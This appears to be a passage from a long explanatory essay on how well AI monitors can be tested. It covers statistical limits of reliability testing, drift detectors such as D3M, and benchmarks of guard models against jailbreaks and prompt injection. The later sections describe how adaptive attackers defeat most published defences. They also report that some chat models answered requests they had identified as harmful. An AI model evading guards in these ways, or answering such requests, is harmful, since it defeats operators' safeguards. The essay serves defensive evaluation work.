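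$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a run of $n$ tests without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. So 1,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, a vendor needs about three million tests without a failure.

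The test inputs also have to come from the same conditions as real use. Three million requests from English-speaking office workers give no upper limit on the failure rate for teenagers writing in Hindi, or for attackers, who choose inputs because they cause failures. Three million known attacks would be more relevant to attackers, but the next attacker may invent a new one.

Someone also has to recognise each failure. Software can send a chatbot three million requests fairly cheaply, but a person checking one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours to review the responses. An automatic grader is faster, but if it detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to $6/n$.

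When the model changes, the count of tests has to start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. The only way they see to rule out such a fault is to run the new version for a long time without trouble. A vendor that retrains its guard every month to keep up with new attacks will have difficulty collecting three million tests of any one version.

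Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how long a clean record is likely to continue. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program's reliability, and the program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but most of that optimism comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one example, someone who needs a program with an even chance of lasting a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, more or less has to believe from the start that it will last that long.

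The same goes for a good track record. If a development method has succeeded in $n$ projects out of $n$, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next project succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes in ten projects give a 92% chance, assuming the new project is like the old ones.

These papers were about aircraft and other machines that must be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability this high.

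Most monitored models don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and some are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would require one copy running for 16 days instead of 10,000 copies running for 114 years. A bank can likewise run years of old loan applications through a scorecard in an afternoon, though the results would apply only to applicants like those who received a loan.

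### Guarantees that hold

**Controlled false alarms.** False alarms from daily tests add up over a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents tests that keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long monitoring continues. The tests are designed to raise an alarm only when a user-chosen measure of error rises significantly, and not for harmless drift. They work for any kind of shift, but they need correct labels, which can arrive late, for at least some predictions.

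A simple bet shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose a hospital can tolerate an error rate of 12%. Its monitor starts with one imaginary pound and bets, on each labelled prediction, that the true rate is higher. It multiplies its money by 1.88 if the model is wrong and by 0.88 if the model is right. At an error rate of exactly 12%, the bet is fair:

$$0.12 \times 1.88 + 0.88 \times 0.88 = 1$$

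In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning one pound into 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 20 pounds, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the money grows by about 2.4% per prediction, and the alarm comes after about 125 labels.

The monitor is not guaranteed to detect a problem quickly. If the error rate rises only to 14%, it needs smaller bets and around 1,700 labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on this approach and also aims to shorten the average delay. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims for similar control of false alarms without new labels. The example of the two hospitals shows that a method without new labels must rely on some link between the available data and the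 model's errors, and that its guarantee can fail if that link no longer holds.

**Conformal prediction** replaces a single answer with a list of answers that has a known chance of including the right one. The carmaker takes 999 labelled images that it didn't use for training, scores each by how badly the correct answer fits the model's output, and finds the 950th smallest score. For a new image, it lists every answer that scores no higher than that. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the scores, so the list includes the correct answer at least 95% of the time.

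The guarantee holds for any model, because a bad model produces longer lists. A car that gets the list "pedestrian, shadow" could slow down. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new images together would not change their probabilities, and drift violates this assumption. The 95% is an average over all images. If 5% of images are taken at night, the list could include the correct answer for only 60% of those and 97% of the others, and the guarantee would still hold.

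**Certified robustness** means there is a proof that no alteration within a certain distance of a given image changes a classifier's answer. Such proofs are possible for some classifiers and don't require trying any attacks. Tramèr cites a 2020 classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. For 39% of the test images, its answer is right and provably unchanged by any such alteration. The best certified detector in his comparison reached 37% for changes of up to 8 levels, close to what we would expect from his theorem.

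The guarantee covers every change within the stated distance, but nothing beyond it. Neither certificate covers an attacker who changes a pixel by 9 levels or puts a sticker on the sign. About six images in ten have no certificate. The 39% was measured on test images, so it applies to a carmaker's cameras only if their images are similar.

### Halving an unknown risk

Let $r_0$ be the chance of harm each time someone uses a system without a monitor, and $r_1$ the chance with one. A claim of risk reduction is $r_1 < r_0$, and a safety guarantee is $r_1 \le b$ for a stated limit $b$.

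Suppose a company has good evidence that its guard halves the risk of a chatbot conversation causing harm, but knows only that the risk without the guard is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. With the guard, the risk is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000. A million conversations would then include between 5 and 500 harmful ones, instead of between 10 and 1,000. That benefit might well justify using the guard, but the company still can't promise fewer than 100 harmful conversations in a million.

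To turn the reduction into a guarantee, the company needs an upper limit on the original risk. If the unguarded chatbot caused no harm in 3,000 representative conversations, the 95% upper limit on $r_0$ would be 1 in 1,000, and the limit on $r_1$ would be 1 in 2,000. This calculation works only if the guard also halves the risk under the test conditions.

A guarantee that a system's rate of harm stays below a limit doesn't imply that its guard reduced the rate. If the rate was 0.1% without a guard, it would still be below 1% with a guard that does nothing.

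The size of the reduction also depends on the response to alarms. Let $d$ be the detection rate, $q$ the share of true alarms that get a response in time, and $e$ the share of the harm that a timely response prevents. If all failures are equally harmful, and false alarms do no harm themselves, then

$$r_1 = r_0\,(1 - d\,q\,e)$$

With 99% detection, a timely response to 60% of true alarms, and responses that prevent 80% of the harm, the risk falls by 48%. Perfect detection would add only half a percentage point to this reduction, while responding in time to 90% of true alarms would raise it to 71%.

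False alarms can also reduce the share of true alarms that get a response. The guard that raised 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million requests detects 99% of attacks. If the staff have time to review only 2,000 of those alarms and can't tell in advance which are real, they will find about 20 of the 100 attacks. A guard with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,090 alarms, so the staff could review them all and find 90 attacks.

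## Controlled tests of tools that look for ordinary failures

Researchers can measure a monitor's detection rate, the $d$ in that formula, without waiting for a deployed model to fail. They take a model and data whose labels they know, then change the data, for example by switching to patients from another hospital. They hide the labels from the monitor and count how often it raises an alarm. Running the same test on unchanged data gives the false-alarm rate. The labels also let them check whether the change made the model less accurate.

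Success in such a test can mean different things. Suppose a hospital starts to receive older patients and its sepsis model begins to miss cases. A monitor could succeed by detecting that the patients are older, by detecting that the model has become less accurate, or by prompting the hospital to act in time to prevent harm.

Earlier trials focused on detecting changes in the inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared detection methods, and Kore and colleagues tested drift detection on real medical images in 2024. More recent trials have put more weight on whether a monitor ignores harmless changes and how many false alarms it raises when run daily.

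### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that aims to flag only harmful shifts. It relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. If these models disagree more about new patients than about the old ones, there is less reason to trust the hospital's model.

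D3M has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a model whose last layer produces a range of possible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The average determines the model's prediction, and random draws from the range stand in for other plausible models.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of patients from the original population whom the model has not trained on. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records the disagreement rate of the set that differs most from the model's own. It does this for 1,000 random batches.
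3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the same figure for a batch of new patients and raises an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the calibration batches.

If $\bar y_i$ is the model's prediction for patient $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in set $k$, the figure for a batch of $m$ patients is

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\right]$$

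Suppose that in 900 of the 1,000 calibration batches of 50 patients, the most dissenting set disagreed with the model on 14 or fewer patients. A new batch with 18 disagreements would trigger an alarm. If nothing had changed, about 10% of new batches would trigger a false alarm.

Neither the calibration nor the later checks need labels, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data. Detectron, an older method based on disagreement, needs the training data and has to adjust a model during monitoring.

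Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if some model that fits the old data well disagrees with the deployed model more on the new data than on the old. If $D(h,f)$ is the share of inputs on which models $h$ and $f$ disagree, the size of the problem is

$$\xi = \max_h \left[D_{\text{new}}(h,f) - D_{\text{old}}(h,f)\right]$$

where $h$ ranges over the models that fit the old data well. This measures how wrong the deployed model could be, not how wrong it is. The researchers prove that the two go together if the increase in disagreement is large enough and the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed. The second condition excludes concept drift, such as the change in what a fever meant at Michigan.

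They also prove limits on false alarms and missed failures, but only for an ideal version of D3M that searches through all the plausible models instead of sampling a few thousand. Even this version detects a harmful shift little more often than it raises false alarms if the largest disagreement on the new data is no greater than on the old data.

D3M would probably also fail to raise an alarm when a model is confidently wrong, because it draws each alternative prediction at random, according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of survival, about 30% of the draws will predict death. Disagreement therefore rises as the model's confidence falls.

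The first tests used three public datasets with shifts that lower accuracy. A heart-disease model trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary received data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a new set that other researchers had collected to resemble the original. A cancer model received lymph-node images from a new hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset. The intended false-alarm rate was 10%.

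| Method | Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M | 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M | 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Detectron | 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier that tells old inputs from new | 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test for a shift in the model's outputs | 50 | 46% | 12% | 87% |

No method was best on all three datasets. The classifier performed best on the heart-patient data, but on the photographs it did worse than a monitor that raised an alarm at random one time in ten.

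D3M's 69% is an average over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so some runs must have missed most of the shifted batches. A hospital would probably train its monitor only once and could easily get a result as bad as those. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than competing methods on small batches and sensitive to its settings. With 200 patients per batch, the standard deviation was only one point.

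The results also depend on how the researchers chose runs and settings. They counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unshifted data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could do the same, because this check needs only old data. But the researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate on the shifted data. A hospital can't tune its monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet, so it should expect a lower detection rate.

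**Harmless shifts.** All three datasets contain harmful shifts, so they can't be used to test whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years, in data that run to the end of 2021. Accuracy barely fell, even though this period includes the start of the pandemic, and D3M raised few alarms compared with its rivals. This is good evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts, but it covers only one model and one kind of change.

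They then trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85. Accuracy fell and D3M detected the change, but so did all the other methods. The older group's death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger one, so the shift was probably too obvious to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one. (An appendix describes the change over time as the harmful shift and the change in age as the harmless one, presumably by mistake.)

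### Comparing drift tests

A monitor that works in a single test may raise too many false alarms when it runs every day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public dataset on people's incomes. Each day's records were a random sample of the original data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days, and with 100 records it did so on 29. With 200 records, it averaged fewer than two days with alarms, and with 300 or more, almost none. We would expect this from chance variation in small bins. It is a good reason not to apply the usual threshold of 0.2 to a hospital ward's daily admissions.

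The study's other results are less convincing. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but none of the three statistical tests averaged more than 0.6 at any batch size. The detailed results are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that it greatly reduced false alarms.

Singh also tested detection by raising only people's ages, by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks features one at a time, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole batches, detected almost nothing. Tan and colleagues simulated tiny shifts in all 100 features. They report that when computing time was limited, their method, which can use maximum mean discrepancy on small batches, detected drift better than earlier methods. Both results could be right, because checking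 features one at a time is better suited to a shift in a single feature, while comparing whole batches is better suited to a shift in all of them.

Tziouvaras and colleagues created drift in wireless-network data by adding classes that were new to the model, such as additional locations. Their two label-free detectors achieved F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.80 to 1.00, up to 0.24 higher than the best of three older methods. New classes are an unusually damaging kind of drift because a model can't correctly classify examples from a class it has no label for. A detector that does well on them might still miss a gradual decline.

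Detection rates are hard to compare when one monitor raises more false alarms than another. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore tried to tune several detectors to raise no false alarms on data without drift, then tested them on separate data. DDM and EDDM, two common methods that track a model's errors, raised false alarms at every setting. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, stopped raising false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every drift in SEA, a standard artificial dataset. ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA drifts. The paper's own method, which places bets much like the hospital monitor that started with one pound, raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect drift.

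The detectors that track errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. *What Changed?* counts this as the wrong diagnosis, because the alarm suggests retraining even though the relation between inputs and answers is the same. But the model had presumably become less accurate, since these detectors respond to errors. A hospital that wants to know when its model misses more cases would probably find the alarm useful.

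Even the meaning of "false-alarm rate" varies between trials. The monitor that raised 27 alarms in 200 days, 19 of them on the 190 good days, has a false-alarm rate of 10% if we divide by the number of good days. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) divides by the number of alarms, excluding repeated alarms about the same drift, which would give 70% if none of the 27 were repeats. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts false alarms per unit of time, which gives about one every ten days. The same paper averages detection delay over only the drifts that a detector finds, so a detector that finds just one drift in ten gets an excellent score for speed if it finds that one quickly.

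### Comparing accuracy estimates

Label-free methods estimate accuracy directly, but their errors tend to be overestimates, so an organisation that relied on them could keep using a failing model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) concludes that methods based on average confidence usually overestimate accuracy after a shift. The same happened with the logistic regression in Kivimäki and colleagues' simulation.

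*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the problem to relying on the model's own outputs, because a shift amplifies their biases. Its method combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and uses the result as a substitute for labels. The paper reports consistently better estimates than earlier methods on a range of datasets. The estimate can still be too high when both models make the same mistake.

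Ranking models may be easier than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models by how well they would do at a different hospital, without labels from that hospital. In the best case, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.943, which for six models means the order was right except that two adjacent models were swapped. Such a ranking would help a hospital choose a model, but the best of the six might still be too inaccurate to use.

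### People looking for weak slices

When a slice discovery tool is used, a person still has to work out what the failures have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested how often people get this right. The participants were 15 computer science students with some machine-learning experience, and the model detected objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in photographs. Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 images. Some came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes. The participants didn't know which were which.

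For each group, the participant described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

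When people were shown randomly chosen mistakes, 35% of their descriptions were correct. The figure was 49% with PlaneSpot, a difference that could be due to chance, and 73% with Domino, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers checked the descriptions against photographs they found with CLIP, which Domino also uses to group images, so the check may have slightly favored Domino. Domino's result is still direct evidence that a tool can help people reach true conclusions about a model.

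The tools also misled people. More than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were wrong, and a description that fitted nearly all the images in a group was no more likely to be right than one that fitted only some. The three people who saw each group all gave the same description only 25% of the time. The study couldn't measure how many weaknesses went unnoticed, because the model's mistakes arose naturally and nobody had a full list.

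Some later trials are less informative because they asked people for their opinions. *HiBug2* (2025) had four practitioners choose the slice discovery method they preferred, and *CLEAR* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing language models' errors, gave 12 people a questionnaire about the tool's usefulness. Such opinions may be unreliable, since the students in the earlier trial found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random mistakes, but many of their descriptions were wrong.

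Knowing a model's weaknesses may not improve decisions either. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people when to distrust a model. This helped people classify pictures with an image model, but didn't help people answer exam questions with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025). They first checked that the language models had weaknesses worth teaching, and found, for example, that five school-maths skills accounted for 38% of GPT-3.5's errors on one test.

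They then tried four automated methods on weaknesses they already knew about. The clustering method from the 2023 study did not identify them accurately. They got closer by giving another language model all the wrong answers and asking what those answers had in common.

Stringham and colleagues also ran a user study in which people predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly. Teaching improved these predictions on a task where it had not improved the accuracy of people's final answers. A person can know that a model is unreliable at algebra but still be unable to solve the problem themselves. The models in this study are now several generations old and may no longer have the same weaknesses, but this difficulty applies to any model.

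### The choice of shift

The main advantage of controlled tests is that researchers know when the model has failed, so they can count the failures a monitor missed. This is rarely possible in real use. Researchers can also give every monitor the same data and repeat a test many times. Repeated tests showed Nguyen and colleagues how much D3M's results varied.

But the researchers also choose the shifts, and artificial ones can be a poor guide to real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared the effects of altered chest X-rays with the effects of real changes in scanners and patients. The best conventional alteration, a change in sharpness, caused falls in accuracy that had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real ones. For generated images that simulated the real changes, the correlation was 0.93, but someone still has to decide which scanner or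 group of patients to simulate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that real shifts can have several causes at once, such as a change in population and a fault in the data, whereas most research on label-free estimates makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

Harmful shifts are also much more common in these tests than in most organisations, so a larger share of a monitor's alarms would be false in real use.

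None of these experiments measured whether an alarm prevented harm. The study of exam questions came closest, because it measured people's final answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospital committees could review D3M's alarms, but their experiments didn't involve a committee or change anyone's treatment. To measure harm avoided, researchers could give the monitor to a random half of the hospitals in a trial and compare patients' outcomes. The trial would have to be large, because if one hospital in ten had a serious model failure each year, a one-year trial with 100 hospitals would include only about five failures in each half.

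## Tests of detectors of hostile inputs and of commercial products

Attackers rewrite prompts to get past guard models, whereas the changes a hospital's drift monitor detects, such as patients getting older, aren't attempts to evade it. A guard model's test score therefore depends on what the attackers in the test know and how hard they try. In a fixed test, someone chooses a set of attacks without regard to the detector, runs them and counts how many it flags. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows of the detector and adjusts to it.

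Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 recorded attacks, and each catches 990. Detector A's ten misses have nothing in common, while detector B's are all of one type, and B would miss any other attack of that type. Both score 99%, but an attacker who tries several types will soon find the one B misses and can then get through every time. B's score also depends heavily on the mix of attacks in the test. If 300 of the 1,000 had been of that type, B would have scored 70%.

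Recorded attacks also go out of date. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) points out that developers often test their defences on published collections of prompts that worked against some earlier model. A guard's developer may even have trained it on the same prompts. The paper reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences examined, although the developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero.

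These defences can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. A guard that takes a day to defeat will still stop people who give up after ten minutes. Fixed tests are useful too, since they take little effort to run and can compare every product on the same attacks. A good score on one is much less informative than a bad score, which shows that the guard will let in anyone who copies a known attack.

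### The F5 test

F5 (2026), which sells security software for websites and applications, announced in March 2026 that its guard product, AI Guardrails, had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs, or 98.36%. F5 commissioned the test from SecureIQLab, a security-testing company in Texas, but says it had no part in designing or running the test.

The other 323 inputs got through. If every attempt had the same 1.64% chance of getting past the guard, independently of the others, someone who made 100 attempts would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once:

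$$1 - 0.9836^{100} \approx 0.81$$

Even then, the language model behind the guard might refuse the request.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher than 81%. Suppose 1.64% of attack techniques always get past the guard and the rest never do. The guard would still block about 98.36% of a large, varied sample, but an attacker who picks one technique at random and sends 100 versions of it would have only a 1.64% chance of getting through. Suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts would also lower the figure.

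Attackers learn from their failures. If an attacker's chance per attempt rose from 1.64% to 5% after the first 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 97%. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or share it, so the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed.

The test covered ten categories of attack. F5's announcement gives scores for five of them, ranging from 98.68% to 99.72%. All five are above the overall score of 98.36%, so at least one other category must be below it. The web page where F5 offers the full report gives one of these lower scores, 95.7% for unsafe outputs. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one attack succeeds would be about 99% in that category, compared with 24% in the category that scored 99.72%. The overall score is therefore of little use to a company that mainly worries about unsafe outputs.

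F5 gives no false-alarm rate in either place. All 19,679 inputs were attacks, so a guard that blocked every message would have scored 100%.

The announcement also reports a separate SecureIQLab test of AI Guardrails combined with F5's web application and API protection (WAAP), a product that screens ordinary web traffic. AI Guardrails alone blocked 99.33% of prompt injections and the combination blocked 95%, so the combination let through more than seven times as large a share.

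The difference probably comes from the tests, since adding a product is unlikely to have weakened the protection. The combined test was much smaller, with about 40 test cases and 2,000 inputs, some of them harmless, and business traffic ran in the background. Its prompt injections may have been harder to detect. Chance could also explain some of the difference, depending on the number of prompt injections, which F5 doesn't state. If there were 20, a score of 95% means one miss, and a guard that blocks 99.33% of such attacks would miss at least one of the 20 about 13% of the time.

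In the combined test, WAAP alone stopped 19% of the attacks on language models, and adding AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. This is direct evidence that the addition reduced risk from the attacks in that test. WAAP alone stopped few of them because it is designed mainly to stop other kinds of attack, and a competing guard might have produced a similar improvement.

### Tests that no vendor commissioned

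SecureIQLab also runs tests at its own expense. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is the plan for one such test, of AI firewalls, and lists 18 products under consideration, including Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and a product from F5. The lab's announcement, *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026), allows for up to 20 vendors.

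The plan has 24 attack scenarios. Eight concern what users send to the model, 13 concern what the model produces, and three concern documents that the system retrieves for the model to use. Another eight scenarios measure false alarms using harmless inputs that resemble attacks, such as training material about prompt injection, order numbers that look like passwords, and a request to summarise a long contract. These inputs are harder to classify than ordinary messages, so they should show more about how well a guard distinguishes attacks from harmless inputs, but the false-alarm rate on them can't be used as the rate for a company's everyday traffic.

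Each product runs with the settings its vendor recommends by default, as it would at many companies. The score depends on logging as well as blocking:

| Response to an attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks it and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks it without logging it | 75% |
| Logs it without blocking it | 25% |
| Does neither | 0% |

If all attacks carry equal weight, a product that blocks every attack but logs none scores 75%, the same as a product that blocks and logs 75 attacks out of 100 and misses the other 25. Rewarding logging makes sense because a company needs logs to investigate an attack. But a buyer who wants to know how many attacks get through has to find the separate counts of blocked and logged attacks.

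The plan set publication for 20 July 2026. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) gives the same date in its listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). Web and news searches found no published results.

SecureIQLab has published results for 12 WAAP products from a related programme, which it also funded itself. Nine of them scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. A buyer can't use this test to choose among those nine, and so many perfect scores suggest that most of its attacks were easy to detect.

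False alarms varied more among the products, which all received the same 1,452 harmless web requests. Four products blocked none of them, the median was nine, and the worst blocked 275, or 18.9%. The lab separately scored another 35 harmless requests meant for language models. With so few requests, a product that blocked none could still have a false-alarm rate of 8% on requests of this kind.

F5 took part in this programme too. According to F5 (2026), its WAAP product scored 92.7% for security, above the average of 86.8%. The product combined with AI Guardrails had scored 97.09% in March. The products and attacks may have differed enough to explain the gap, so it does not show that the lab is stricter when no vendor is paying.

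### Independent comparisons of guard models

Academic researchers had compared several guards before SecureIQLab described its plan as the first independent method for testing AI firewalls. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced the BELLS benchmark and tested five specialised guards and six general language models on harmless, borderline and harmful prompts, both in plain form and as jailbreaks.

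The general models did better. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 whether each prompt was harmful, it caught about 87% of the harmful ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. A specialised product called LLM Guard raised no false alarms and caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost none of the undisguised harmful questions. (Judging by its detailed results, the paper's summary table appears to swap the headings for these two rates.) Two other products, Lakera Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo, had false-alarm rates of 10.1% and 18.9%.

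The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised products. Mariaccia and colleagues treated detecting all kinds of misuse as a single ability, whereas a company might buy one guard for jailbreaks and another for harmful content.

The results also support using guards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it correctly identified as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half of those it identified. Even a second copy of the same model, used only to check requests, could have blocked those answers.

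These models are now several generations old. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 newer systems from 17 developers and mostly used each specialised guard only for its main purpose. A selection of their results shows how much the ranking depends on the task:

| System | Type | Task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | Specialised | Harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% |
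| gpt-oss-120b | General | Harmful requests | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | Jailbreaks | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | Jailbreaks | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | Prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Specialised | Prompt injection | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On plainly harmful requests, the best specialised guards now match the best general models. The typical guard is also about five times faster than the typical general model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier, performed well when others tested it. It detected 95.8% of harmful answers with no false alarms.

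The guard raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 300 harmless requests, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The researchers ran the test five times, but this doesn't change the limit because they used the same requests each time. They also left out borderline requests, which a guard is probably most likely to get wrong. A large service that wants to block no more than one harmless message in 1,000 would need to test far more messages.

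Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests. These prompts are innocent requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the guard would not necessarily block ordinary customers at that rate. Waibl and colleagues count flagging them as a mistake, though a vendor could reasonably reply that anyone who disguises a request deserves suspicion. If the guard flags nearly all disguised requests, its 95.3% detection rate shows mainly that it recognises the disguise. If half of the disguised requests were harmful, only 54% of its alarms about them would be correct.

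General models had a median false-alarm rate of 14.2% on these prompts, compared with 50.4% for specialised guards. Newer or larger models improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but its detection rate rose by only about one percentage point, to 77.7%. No general model detected more than 69.2% of prompt injections. The researchers had asked the models to look for harm, and asking them to look for injected instructions might have produced better results.

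Here too, a system can do well on average but poorly on one type of attack. The researchers' own collection of jailbreaks used 13 techniques. For one of these, the median detection rate was 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks.

BELLS-O is a fixed test that leaves out attacks optimised against a particular system, attacks spread over several messages, and real traffic. The results are good evidence about which guards recognise known patterns, but a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these detection rates suggest.

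### Developers' own figures

Nasr and colleagues list Meta's paper on PromptGuard 2 among those that relied on fixed sets of attacks, so the detector's 97.5% detection rate may not hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

Meta's false-alarm rate of 1% is also uncertain. PromptGuard 2 averaged above 25% on Waibl and colleagues' harmless jailbreaks, but that average depends on one dataset whose harmless prompts are all variations on a single sentence, so the same mistake can be counted hundreds of times. Neither figure is a good estimate for a company whose customers write about other things.

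Outsiders can't run this kind of comparison on every guard. Mariaccia and colleagues note that Anthropic reported strong internal results for its constitutional classifiers, but they had no access to the classifiers. Waibl and colleagues also left them out, because other companies can't install them in their own systems. Anyone can send prompts to a chatbot that has such a guard, but it may be hard to tell whether the guard or the model stopped an attack.

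Developers have an advantage because they can test a guard on real traffic. In the month-long trial described earlier, Anthropic's guard flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Unless many of its users' harmless messages are very unusual, this result is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than a test on 300 prompts written for a benchmark, though it doesn't show how many attacks the guard missed.

### What a buyer should ask

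The source of the test data can favour one product even when nobody intends it. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral won by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. The researchers became suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. They had a different model reword the 380 harmful ones, and the winner's rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the winner had partly been recognising a related model's writing style.

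NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* describes a method for testing AI security products in which vendors don't see all the test cases beforehand. Withholding cases makes it harder for vendors to tune a product to the test, but it doesn't make a fixed test adaptive.

A vendor that commissions a test can decide which results to advertise, even if others do the testing. A lab that pays for its own tests may still have a financial interest in the results. SecureIQLab sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, and a vendor with a bad score has little reason to buy. The lab says that vendors' participation does not affect their scores. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, but they can't withdraw just because they dislike the results.

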